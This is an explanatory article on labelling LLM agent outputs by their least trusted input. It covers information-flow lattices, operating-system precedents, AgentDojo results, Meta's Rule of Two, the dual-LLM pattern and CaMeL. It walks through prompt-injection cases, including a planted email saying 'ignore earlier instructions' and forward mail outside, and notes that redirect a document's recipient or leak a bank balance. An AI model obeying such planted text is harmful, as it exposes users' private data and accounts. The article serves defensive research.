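# Labelling a language model's output by its least trusted input

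## Trust labels and the rule of the least trusted input

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that restricts where data, and anything computed from it, may go after a program has gained access to it. An ordinary access check determines only who may open a file. Information-flow control usually works by labelling each piece of data, computing each result's label from the labels of its inputs, and blocking any operation that would send a result somewhere its label forbids.

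In the last few years researchers have applied this method to language models. Software often assembles a model's input from several sources, and nothing in the output shows which source shaped it. A summary of ten documents may draw on all ten, on one, or on a single sentence that somebody planted in the ninth. The cautious answer is the least-trusted-input rule, which gives the output the label of the least trusted thing the model read. If the input labels are right, the rule never misses an untrusted influence, but it also marks much harmless output as untrusted.

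### The agent loop and prompt injection

The rule matters most for agents, which are programs that let a language model act through software tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes their standard design, the agent loop. A conversation begins with a system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and a user message that states the task. The program passes the whole conversation to the model along with a description of the available tools. The model replies either with text for the user or with a request to call a tool, for instance to read the three newest emails. Both kinds of reply are only text, so the model cannot run the tool itself. The program recognises a tool request by its structure and decides whether to execute it. If it does, it appends the result to the conversation as a tool message and calls the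 model again with the longer conversation. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer.

A model's context is everything it receives for one call. The planner is the part of the agent that decides which tool to call next, and in a simple agent it is just the model, given the full conversation. The program joins all the messages into a single string before each call, so the developer's instructions, the user's request and the body of a stranger's email reach the model through the same channel.

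That shared channel makes prompt injection possible, where a model follows text planted in data as if it were an instruction. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails on a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model complies, the attacker receives private mail without accessing the user's computer.

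In their survey of 128 papers, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this variant indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls only some outside resource that the agent happens to retrieve. They list it alongside real incidents, including injections that gave attackers access to private GitHub repositories. They also sort tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something, such as by sending mail or running a command. An agent with both kinds can read a stranger's text and then act on it.

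Developers can train models to resist planted instructions, or filter what goes in and comes out. Costa and colleagues object that such defences work only with some probability, and that the usual supplement of asking users to confirm each risky step wears them down until they approve everything. A label records where an email came from, which is often easy to establish. It doesn't depend on judging whether the email is an attack, which nobody can do reliably from the wording. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* that corporate mail servers already mark outside messages as external and office suites carry document classifications. Data with no label can take the most restrictive one.

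Ordinary code can then check the label against a policy before each tool call and refuse a consequential action, meaning one with effects that matter outside the agent, if the label is untrusted. This check works the same way even if the injection has fooled the model.

All of this depends on assumptions about the starting labels. Siddiqui and colleagues assume the labels are supplied and correct. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages, the system message, the tool descriptions and the model itself as trusted. Kim and colleagues list attacks that break the assumption about tools by hiding instructions in a tool's name or description. A scheme that marks every tool description as trusted has no defence against these attacks.

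### Labels, their order and the join

The simplest integrity label has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). They are ordered T ⊑ U, which means that trusted data may go anywhere untrusted data may go. Untrusted is the higher label because the order ranks labels by how much they restrict the use of data.

The join, written ⊔, combines two labels into the lowest label that lies at or above both. So T ⊔ T = T, while T ⊔ U = U and U ⊔ U = U. Siddiqui and colleagues define the label of a whole context as the join over its parts. For a context C made of pieces c₁ to cₙ, where ℓ(c) is the label of piece c:

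L(C) = ℓ(c₁) ⊔ ℓ(c₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(cₙ)

The order of the pieces and any repetition among them do not affect the label. Adding a piece can raise the label or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. One untrusted email among a hundred trusted documents gives the same label as a hundred untrusted emails, because the join does not average the labels.

Two values say nothing about whom the data depends on, so Costa and colleagues also use sets of people as labels. Suppose Alice and Bob can edit a budget note, Bob and Carol can edit a schedule, and an agent merges the two documents into a report. Any of the three could have written the sentence that shaped the report. The integrity label is the set of possible writers, and the join is set union:

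{Alice, Bob} ∪ {Bob, Carol} = {Alice, Bob, Carol}

Now let the same pairs be the permitted readers. Alice has no right to see the schedule and Carol has no right to see the note, so the report may go only to Bob. For confidentiality labels the join is set intersection:

{Alice, Bob} ∩ {Bob, Carol} = {Bob}

Combining documents makes the report's set of writers grow and its set of readers shrink, and both changes move the report up the order. The set of readers can even become empty. If the agent also draws on a third document that only Alice and Carol may read, the intersection of the reader sets is empty, so nobody may open the report.

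A system can track both properties by giving each piece of data a pair of labels and joining each label separately. A page from the public web is untrusted and public, and a record from a company database is trusted and confidential. A context that holds both is untrusted and confidential, which is the worst combination because an attacker's planted text reaches the same model as the secrets. The two labels support different checks. Costa and colleagues note that checking only who may read the data limits where stolen data can go but does not stop an injection from steering the agent.

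### Denning's lattice and Biba's low-water mark

The join comes from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), a paper about secrecy in time-sharing computers. Denning wanted to guarantee that no program, or group of programs working together, could move data from a higher security classification to a lower one. Her model assigns each object a security class and has an operator that combines classes. For any function f, the class of the result f(a₁, …, aₙ) is the combination of the classes of a₁ to aₙ.

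Denning assumed that this operator does not depend on f. This makes the rule easy to apply to language models, since it labels the result the same way whether f is addition or a neural network. It also makes the rule blunt, because the result gets the label of the least trusted input even when f ignores that input.

She then argued that the operator must be the least upper bound, or join. The combined class must lie at or above each input's class. Otherwise a system might permit c := a + b while forbidding c := a, and a program could set b to 0 and use the first statement to do the second. The combined class must also be no higher than necessary. If a and b may each flow into c's class, a program could copy them into two variables of that class and multiply the copies, so the system must allow the combination too. With a few mild assumptions about the order, this gives the structure mathematicians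 call a lattice, which is why papers on agents still use the term "label lattices".

Denning also distinguished explicit from implicit flows of information. In an explicit flow, a statement transfers content from one variable to another. In an implicit flow, a value decides whether a statement runs. Her example is the line "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts out nonzero. Afterwards anyone who sees b can tell whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran. Fenton's Data Mark Machine, an earlier design that she describes, handled implicit flows by giving the running program a class. The machine combined that class with the condition's class when it entered a conditional, and restored the old class when it left.

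In 1977, Kenneth Biba adapted classification levels, which protect secrets, to protect integrity by keeping bad data from corrupting good data. *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, a project page from a systems security group at Stony Brook University, contrasts two policies of this kind. Under Biba's strict policy, a program keeps one integrity level throughout, so somebody must choose the level in advance, and the system refuses some operations that would have been safe. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program that reads something less trusted than itself drops to that level and continues running.

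A program under this policy therefore always has the trust level of the least trusted thing it has read so far. The least-trusted-input rule applies the same policy to a language model's context.

### What went wrong in operating systems

Operating system designers tried the low-water-mark policy decades before anyone applied it to a language model, with discouraging results. The best-documented attempt is LOMAC, a Linux kernel module that Timothy Fraser (2001) presented in *LOMAC*. It divided the machine into two levels, with system programs and configuration files high and users' files, downloads and network servers low. A low process could not modify high files. A high process that read a low file, or received anything from the network, dropped to low and stayed there. Fraser explained that the rule was this severe because LOMAC could not distinguish a program that had read bad data and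 still worked properly from one that the data had taken over.

The first problem came from programs that lost rights halfway through a job. In a mailing-list post titled *LWM*, Fraser (2000) recalled running a common pair of commands in early prototypes, one to list the running processes and one to display that list page by page, connected by a pipe. The first program read some low-level system data, dropped to low, and could no longer write to its own pipe, which was still high, so the user saw a blank screen.

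Fraser's fix was to treat all the programs in one job as a single unit, so that demoting one demoted them all. This let the data pass through, but it also demoted programs that had read no low-trust data themselves, and it still caused problems with some scheduled jobs.

The Stony Brook group calls this failure self-revocation. A program loses privileges it was relying on because of its own legitimate read, and it fails in ways its developers never planned for. LOMAC's case involved a pipe, but under SLIM, a similar scheme proposed for Linux, the same thing could happen to a program's own files. In a 2006 thread on the Linux kernel mailing list, Kylene Jo Hall described a process that is writing to a file in a user's home directory and then reads an untrusted file. The kernel allows the read, marks the process untrusted, and revokes its write access to all the user's files, including those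 it already has open. Someone replied that this often achieves little, because a program that has once opened a file for writing has other ways of getting data through. The Stony Brook system instead stops the program from opening the low-integrity file, because more programs can handle a failed open than a failed write.

The other problem was gradual. Because levels only fall, everything in a running system drifts towards the lowest one, which the literature calls label creep. Siddiqui and colleagues cite Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) for the term. LOMAC hid the drift from ordinary users by placing their files at the lowest level from the start. The drift affected administrators more. Text editors and compilers that needed the shared temporary directory could not run at the high level, because every file there was low. An earlier version with three levels protected more of the user's data,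 but it forced people to keep separate editors open for files of different levels, and Fraser dropped it.

To keep the system usable, LOMAC also exempted a short list of programs from demotion, including the remote-login service and the program that writes system logs. Fraser acknowledged that if an attacker takes over an exempt program while it runs at the high level, LOMAC does nothing to contain it.

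However, Fraser once reinstalled LOMAC on his chief scientist's workstation and forgot to mention it, and the scientist noticed nothing for eleven days. Fraser calls this anecdotal, and the scientist used the machine only lightly. Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014), in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*, judged that mainstream systems had left most of this research unused because strict information flow interferes with functionality. LOMAC did survive as an optional FreeBSD module, and Debian's copy of the manual page *MAC_LOMAC(4)* still describes its floating labels. But the users who could tolerate the policy were mostly those whose work never needed the high level.

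### Why a language model is a harder case

For an ordinary program the rule can be less coarse, because software can apply it to one statement at a time. Each statement has named inputs and a named output, so b := a + 1 passes the label of a to b and to nothing else. A variable computed from trusted data stays trusted even if there is untrusted data elsewhere in memory. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, a 1977 follow-up by Dorothy and Peter Denning, presents a procedure for doing this analysis before the program runs, simple enough to include in most compilers of the time.

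A language model has nothing comparable to trace. It produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and it computes the probabilities for each token from the entire context. One could in principle push labels through every multiplication, but in the usual transformer design this would give the same label as the join. That is because a single layer of attention, the operation that mixes information between positions in the text, is enough to make the number at each position depend on every token before it. Most of those dependencies are tiny, but a label doesn't record their size.

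Costa and colleagues label a model's reply with the join of the labels of everything in the query, on the grounds that labels cannot be propagated precisely through a language model. Siddiqui and colleagues agree that this is safe but call it overly pessimistic. In their example, an agent retrieves several documents, one of them from an untrusted website, and could have given the same answer from the trusted ones alone. The join still marks the answer untrusted, so a tool that requires trusted input will refuse it. This is over-tainting, or label creep, which Kim and colleagues list among the open problems of information-flow control for agents. They warn that it can make an agent unusable.

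An agent loop makes this worse, because a tool result stays in the context and the model reads it again at every later call. Fenton's machine restored a program's earlier class at the end of a conditional, but a conversation has no equivalent point where its earlier label can be restored. The model's replies also go back into the context with the labels they inherited, so deleting an untrusted email afterwards does not make the conversation trusted.

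A language model's context also holds instructions and data in one string. In an ordinary program, an untrusted file can change the values computed but, barring bugs, cannot add new operations. An untrusted sentence in a model's context can change a word in a summary or which tool the model calls next.

In one respect, a language model is easier to handle than a process under LOMAC, because software can always start a new call without the untrusted text. The output of that call depends only on its context and the fixed model, whereas a process that has dropped to low cannot be cleared of what it read. Designs that hide untrusted data from the planner depend on this property of model calls.

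### An example with three emails

One hypothetical task, adapted from scenarios that Costa and colleagues use, is enough to compare the different ways of labelling an agent's output. A user asks an agent to summarise the three newest emails, send the summary to the user's manager, and create a calendar entry if one of the emails asks for a meeting. Two of the emails come from colleagues and one from a stranger. The manager is allowed to read everything in the mailbox, so only integrity is at stake.

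| Part of the context | Who wrote it | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| System message | The developer | Trusted |
| Request | The user | Trusted |
| Email 1 | A colleague | Trusted |
| Email 2 | A colleague | Trusted |
| Email 3 | A stranger | Untrusted |

Before the agent reads any mail, its context is trusted. Once the program appends the three emails, the join is T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U, and every later reply is untrusted. A policy check that requires a trusted context for consequential actions will then block both sending a message and creating a calendar entry, even if the stranger only asked about parking.

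Refusing the summary is more reasonable than refusing the recipient. The summary contains the stranger's words in some form, which is an explicit flow, so a reader has grounds to distrust it. The user, however, named the manager as the recipient before the agent opened any email.

Whether the stranger influenced the calendar entry depends on which email asks for the meeting. If Email 2 does, and Email 3 does not mention meetings, the stranger's text did not affect the entry and the untrusted label is over-tainting. If Email 3 makes the request, the stranger's text determined whether the agent acted, which is an implicit flow, and probably supplied the date and time as well. Email 3 may also be an attack, with an instruction to leave Email 2 out of the summary or forward the mailbox to an outside address. The join gives the same label in all three cases.

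## One label for the whole conversation

The simplest way to apply the least-trusted-input rule to an agent is to keep one label for the whole conversation and check it before every tool call. Costa and colleagues call this design the basic planner with taint tracking. They use it as a baseline for FIDES, their own more elaborate planner, but it is also the most direct test of the rule.

### How the label moves through the agent loop

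The program stores the conversation so far and one label for all of it. The system message and the user's request normally start as trusted and public.

1. A message arrives with its own label. The program appends it to the conversation and replaces the running label with the join of the old label and the new one.
2. If the message came from the user or from a tool, the program sends the whole conversation to the model. The model's reply inherits the running label.
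3. If the reply requests a tool, the program copies the reply's label onto the tool's name and onto each of its arguments.
4. Ordinary code compares those labels with the policy for that tool. If they fail, the tool does not run.
5. If they pass, the tool runs. Its result takes the join of the labels of the call and of all the stored data the tool may have read, and it returns to the loop as a new message.
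6. If the reply is an answer to the user, the loop ends and the answer keeps its label.

A tool's result takes the label of the call as well as the label of the data. If the agent opens the user's own calendar after reading a stranger's email, the result is labelled untrusted, because the stranger may have influenced what the agent looked up. Anything the tool writes takes the same label, so a note the agent saves then will make any later conversation that reads it untrusted.

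The scheme allows finer labels than the basic planner can use. A tool can label each field of its result separately, for example marking a timestamp as trusted and a message body as untrusted. But the planner appends the entire result to the conversation, which has one label joined from all its contents, so the timestamp is then treated as untrusted too. The planner also takes a tool call's name and arguments from a single reply, so they always carry the same label.

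### The two policies

Step 4 compares the labels with a policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from largely the same group at Microsoft, calls the two basic policies "trusted action" and "permitted flow".

The trusted-action policy lets a consequential call through only if the model produced it in a trusted context. For a tool f with arguments 1 to n, the condition is

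ℓ(f) ⊔ ℓ(1) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(n) = T

The permitted-flow policy covers tools that send data. It allows a call only if everyone who would receive the data already has the right to read it (R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients and S is the set of people who may read the data).

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post by the same group for software developers, gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered mail in an inbox. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who has no right to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of any reply it drafts are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send Marco the figures on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

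Unfortunately, a reply to Priya about her own figures also fails the check, because she is not in {Alex}. One label for the whole conversation cannot show that a particular draft used only Priya's email.

A system can require both policies or accept either. Kolluri and colleagues accept either for tools that send data out. A user can then deliberately share a private document with someone new, because the request arises in a trusted context, but an injected instruction cannot trigger the same sharing. Security researchers call this robust declassification. Kolluri and colleagues require a trusted context for other consequential tools, such as those that move money.

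### The three emails, step by step

Under the trusted-action policy, the task with the three emails runs into trouble as soon as the mail arrives.

| New message | Its label | Running label | Policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | T | T | None |
| User's request | T | T | None |
| Model asks to read three emails | T | T | Passes, since reading mail is not consequential |
| The three emails | U | U | None |
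| Model asks to send the summary to the manager | U | U | Fails |
| Model asks to create the calendar entry | U | U | Fails |

The formal version of the algorithm aborts the loop at the first failed check. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues instead let the model continue after telling it that the policy had stopped the call, which is why the table has a last row. The agent can still show the user the summary, because Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential. The user can then forward the summary by hand.

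The order in which the agent reads the emails also matters. Suppose it fetched them one at a time and Email 2, from a colleague, asked for the meeting. The agent could create the calendar entry while the running label was still trusted, then read the stranger's email. Sending the summary would still fail, because the agent has to read all three emails before writing it.

If the system accepted either policy for both tools, both calls would go through, because the manager may read everything in the mailbox and a calendar entry with no guests reveals nothing to anybody. But a calendar entry that the stranger asked for would go through too.

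### The case for the rule

The argument for such a coarse label is that it doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is. The label stays the same even if a stranger writes that the email comes from the developer or that the user has already approved the transfer.

Microsoft bases its argument on the pessimistic assumption that an attacker's injection, or a mistake by the model, can make the agent do anything it could do at a user's request. That assumption is a reason to want a check that does not rely on the model's judgement.

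Kolluri and colleagues attach two conditions to the guarantee, correct labels and correctly specified policies. It also covers only tool calls. If the stranger's email persuades the model to leave Email 2 out of the summary, no tool call looks wrong, and the user receives a misleading answer whose untrusted label a good interface might display. (The formal version of the guarantee has further limits, which concern implicit flows.)

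### AgentDojo and its labels

To measure how much the checks hinder an agent, Costa and colleagues used *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents that read untrusted data. It simulates a bank, a travel booking service, the team chat program Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. It contains 97 user tasks, such as summarising unread mail or paying a bill. Costa and colleagues also count 36 injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have, such as getting the agent to send money to the wrong account.

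AgentDojo has no built-in injection texts, according to Invariant Labs, a company that helped create the benchmark. Researchers supply an attack, which is a way of wording the planted instruction, and AgentDojo inserts the text at marked places such as the body of an email. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the text sits within realistic content rather than at the end of a tool's response. When the agent has finished, fixed code checks the simulated environment to see whether the agent sent the message or transferred the money, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

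The original paper lists 629 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal, and the 2026 description lists more than 900, presumably because the benchmark has grown. Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task from the same environment. They used the Tool Knowledge attack, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools and plants instructions for a particular sequence of tool calls.

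AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one injection task targets it. Because some attacks use the body of an email, all email bodies count as untrusted, including those from the user's coworkers. They acknowledged that this rule could be more lenient, since mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, but they wanted a clear baseline. For confidentiality, they took an email's readers to be its sender and recipients.

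This choice limits what can be concluded from the results, because the untrusted fields are, by construction, the ones that contain the attacks. The experiment therefore tests whether the checks work when the labels are right, and it cannot show what happens when somebody labels a dangerous field as trusted. On ordinary mail, the choice is stricter than labelling by sender.

The policies were milder than the one in the table above. Five tools, which send email or chat messages, create calendar entries or append to files, had to satisfy only one of the two policies. The permitted-flow check for these tools also refused any message with an untrusted link, because a link can carry private data to an outside server. Another 21 tools, including those that transfer money, change passwords, delete files and book hotels, required a trusted context. Only the tool that adds guests to a calendar event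 had to satisfy both policies.

### What the checks prevented and what they cost

AgentDojo counted 160 successful injections against the basic planner using OpenAI's GPT-4o without checks. Costa and colleagues reviewed them by hand and judged 152 genuine. With the checks on, they found no genuine injections. Twenty genuine injections succeeded against the best defence without labels that they tested, in which the model, before starting work, discards the tools it does not expect to need.

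AgentDojo's code still recorded successful attacks on the checked planner, eleven in travel and seven in Slack. Some were scoring errors. One Slack test, for example, checks only whether the agent requested a tool, so it counts an invitation that the policy had blocked. Other cases are more debatable. One injection creates a calendar event with no guests, which the policy allows, and another gets the agent to recommend a particular destination, which involves no tool call. The zero therefore means that no injection violated the policy, but an attacker could still add calendar entries and influence what the agent recommends.

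With one label for the whole conversation, the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks when there was no attack. Costa and colleagues also ran o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it replies. The figures are the percentages of tasks the basic planner completed, averaged over five runs.

| Environment | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, checks | o1, no checks | o1, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
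| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 87.6 | 17.1 |

The Slack tasks were affected most because even channel names count as untrusted. One task asks the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The agent has to list the channels first, which taints the conversation, and adding a user requires a trusted context, so it can't add her. In banking, a typical task is to read a file and do what it says, such as schedule a payment, but reading the file blocks the payment.

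GPT-4o and o1 both completed, on average, six of the sixteen banking tasks, which suggests that a better model would not help much. The limit seems to come from the labels, since they can block a call the task needs even when the model plans perfectly. Both models are old by now, but this part of the result should hold up better than the rest for newer models.

The travel results barely changed, because many travel tasks need only tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data reaches the wrong reader, and in this environment none did. GPT-4o's apparent gain of three points is smaller than the spread between its runs. The rule's effect on performance therefore depends heavily on which actions the policy treats as dangerous. If every travel task had ended in a hotel booking, the travel results would probably have been closer to the banking results.

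The clearest sign of over-tainting is that the checks cut GPT-4o's completion rate in half on the workspace tasks. Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks by hand and found that in 95 percent of the workspace tasks, the sequence of tool calls does not depend on anything the agent reads. For example, a user who asks the agent to send a summary of three emails to a named person has already determined which tools it should use.

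With attacks present, the completion rate in Slack fell from 67.6 percent without checks to 9.5 percent with them. The check blocks the user's calls along with the attacker's because the running label is the same for both.

### What counts as a fair comparison

Kolluri and colleagues think these tables make the checks look worse than they are. The planner without checks may make any tool call, while the checked planner fails a task if the policy blocks one necessary call. In practice, few people would run the unchecked planner that way. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, runs read-only tools automatically in Visual Studio Code but asks the user to approve other calls. The tables in effect compare an agent that has a person available to approve every call with one that has nobody to approve the calls its policy blocks.

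They propose two measures to correct this. The first, TCR@k, is the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals per task. The unchecked figures above correspond to TCR@∞ and the checked figures to TCR@0. The second, human-in-the-loop load, is the total number of approvals across all completed tasks. On AgentDojo, a basic planner with checks reduced this load by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks, because calls made before any taint arrived no longer needed approval.

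This gain is real but modest. Kolluri and colleagues measured it without attacks and assumed that a person would approve every blocked call in a successful run. Approving every call provides no protection, so fewer requests improve security only if people read each one more carefully as a result. That is plausible, but the measure does not test it.

The running label also requires repeated approvals after the first untrusted item. Kolluri and colleagues describe a harmless email with a to-do list of ten items, each needing a consequential call. Under the basic scheme, the user has to approve all ten calls, because approving one doesn't change the label. If the user could endorse the email once as trusted for this purpose, the agent could complete all ten items without further approval.

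### How quickly the label stops informing

AgentDojo's tasks are short, and a running label gets worse with length. Suppose each item that the agent reads is untrusted with probability p, independently of the others. The context stays trusted only if every one of its n items is trusted, which has probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each item independently has a probability p = 0.1 of being untrusted, the context is still trusted about 48 percent of the time after 7 items, about 12 percent after 20, and about 0.5 percent after 50. On average, the first untrusted item is the tenth.

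By then the label carries almost no information. A two-valued label can hold at most 1 bit of information, when both values are equally likely. Here it has close to 1 bit after 7 items, 0.53 bits after 20 and less than 0.05 after 50. Marking every fifty-item conversation "untrusted" without looking at it would give the correct label 99.5 percent of the time. The trusted-action check then effectively bans consequential actions in long conversations.

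Cleaner sources delay this but do not prevent it. With p = 0.01, a context of 50 items has about a 61 percent chance of staying trusted, and the chance falls below 50 percent at 69 items.

The assumption of independence is too pessimistic for some kinds of work, because untrusted items tend to cluster. An agent that spends a session in a company's private code may never read text from outsiders, while one that browses the web loses its trusted label on the first page. If one session in ten consisted entirely of outside material and the other nine contained none, a tenth of all items would still be untrusted, but 90 percent of sessions would stay trusted at any length. A single running label works well for work already sorted by source, but very poorly for a general assistant that reads everything in one conversation.

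### Limiting a session without labels

If most long sessions end up untrusted anyway, a developer might skip the labels and decide in advance what a session can do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), partly inspired by the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", takes this approach. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The properties are the ability to process untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three and cannot continue in a fresh context, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent.

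The agent in the three-email example has all three properties. Meta discusses a similar mail assistant and gives several ways to remove one of them. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which would leave the stranger's email out of the summary. It could run without real private data, though that rarely makes sense outside a test environment. It could also send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. If the manager were on the trusted list, the summary would go out without approval, which the trusted-action policy would not permit.

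The running label can also be less restrictive than Meta's rule. Meta's first property concerns what an agent can process, even if nothing untrustworthy turns up, whereas the label changes only when the agent reads something untrusted. If all three emails came from colleagues one morning, an agent with a running label (and labels based on the sender) could send the summary anywhere the user asked. Under Meta's rule, an agent open to strangers' mail would need the same restrictions as on any other day.

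The two schemes also disagree about agents that hold no secrets. Meta would let a research assistant read arbitrary web pages and submit forms on them, provided that its browser holds no private data. If the trusted-action policy treats submitting a form as consequential, it would block the assistant from submitting one after it had read a page. A policy that considers trust and privacy labels together can come closer to Meta's rule. In a scenario from Microsoft, a stranger files an issue (a request or bug report) in an open code repository, asking an agent to copy material from a private repository into a public comment. Once the agent has read the issue and the private material, its context is untrusted and private, and the policy forbids it from posting publicly. The policy reaches Meta's condition by tracking what the agent has read instead of fixing its abilities beforehand.

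Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary precautions, such as giving an agent no more access than its task needs. It warns that a user may confirm a request blindly and that an injection can still put false statements in an answer.

It also allows an agent to change configuration during a session if the change blocks an attack path. An agent might start with access to the internet and no private data, then later gain access to internal systems and lose the ability to communicate externally. An injection from the web may still be in its context, but has no way to send anything out. The switch goes only one way, as it does for a program under LOMAC that has read a low file, but here the developer chooses when the agent gives up its rights.

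## The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

Under Meta's rule, an agent gives up one of its abilities for a whole session. The abilities can instead be divided between two models within a single task, so that the model reading strangers' text has no tools and the model with the tools never reads that text. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), and most later systems that keep untrusted text away from the planner build on it.

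### Two models and a controller

Willison's privileged model takes the user's requests and can call every tool. His quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else an outsider may have written. It has no tools, and Willison expects it may "go rogue at any moment". An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools, calls both models and stores results in named variables.

Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email and names the result $VAR1. The controller fetches the email and stores its text as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a quarantined summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the reply as $VAR2, and tells the privileged model only that the step is complete. The privileged model writes an answer containing the name $VAR2, and the controller fills in the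 summary when it displays the answer.

An instruction hidden in the email therefore never reaches a model that could carry it out. The least-trusted-input rule still applies to each call, but the privileged model's context contains only the user's words and some variable names, so it stays trusted no matter how much email the agent handles.

Willison lets one kind of quarantined output through. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the reply is exactly one of them and pass it on. (FIDES makes much more use of such typed answers.)

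He also called his solution "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also use the summary shown to the user to persuade them to paste scrambled private data into a website.

### An attack that leaves the plan alone

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found another gap. Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it was new to him. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan to find the notes, have the quarantined model extract the name and address, fetch the document, and send it.

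An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, without changing this plan. The agent then makes the tool calls the user asked for, but sends the document to the attacker.

The pattern protects the control flow (which tools run and in what order) but not the data flow (the values that go into those calls). A name like $VAR2 hides a value from the privileged model but does not record where the value came from.

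### How CaMeL runs a request

The DeepMind researchers responded with CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which keeps the two models and replaces the step-by-step controller with a program. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, released in 2025 and published at the SaTML security conference in 2026.

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python, before any tool has run.
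2. A custom interpreter parses the program and evaluates it piece by piece. As *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes, the restricted language has no user-defined or recursive functions.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the type of the answer, for instance an email address. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable.
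4. The interpreter attaches "capabilities" to every value, which record its sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy for that tool. If the check fails, the call does not run unless the user approves it.
6. If the program crashes, the privileged model can try again with a new one. CaMeL censors the error messages first, because they could contain untrusted text.

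Requiring a typed answer would not have protected Bob's document, because the attacker's address is a valid email address. CaMeL's records help because they trace the address to the notes, and the policy for sending mail requires a trusted recipient. The email goes out if the address is already trusted under the user's policies. Otherwise, CaMeL can ask the user.

Willison points out that this also benefits privacy, because the provider of the privileged model never receives the contents of the user's files. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined model could be smaller and run on the user's own machine.

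### One label per value

CaMeL keeps the least-trusted-input rule but takes the join over the inputs of a single statement instead of everything the agent has read. It can do this because the privileged model has turned the agent's work into an ordinary program. The interpreter can't track data inside the quarantined model, so it has to label that model's answer with the join of everything in the call.

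The way the program splits work into calls therefore limits how precise the labels can be. If the privileged model's program passes ten documents to the quarantined model in one call, a single untrusted document makes the whole answer untrusted, whereas with a separate call for each document, the other nine answers can stay trusted.

The gain is large in long sessions, because an argument's label depends only on the items that went into it. If each item independently has a 10 percent chance of being untrusted, an argument taken from two items has an 81 percent chance of being trusted. This is still true after the agent has read fifty items, when a label for the whole conversation would almost certainly be untrusted.

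Arguments to the same call can also have different labels. For example, an email can have a trusted recipient and an untrusted body, and a policy can require trust only for the recipient. The basic planner did not allow this.

### When untrusted data chooses the branch

Following values from statement to statement catches explicit flows but misses implicit ones. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give an example about secrecy in which an injected program sends the fixed message "rich!" to an outsider if the user's bank balance exceeds some threshold. The message contains no private data, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above the threshold.

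CaMeL has a stricter mode for this, in which the value that decides a branch also taints what happens inside it. The mechanism is a program-counter label. A program counter keeps track of where a program is in its execution, and its label joins the labels of all the decisions that led there. When a program reaches a conditional with condition c, the interpreter raises the program-counter label, pc, and it then includes the raised label in every call inside the branch:

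pc′ = pc ⊔ ℓ(c)

ℓ(call) = pc′ ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the arguments of the call. In the example, the condition depends on the private balance, so the call that sends "rich!" becomes private too, and the interpreter refuses it. Fenton's Data Mark Machine used the same technique in the 1970s. The technique is hard to implement correctly, and Garby and colleagues found assignments that CaMeL fails to track.

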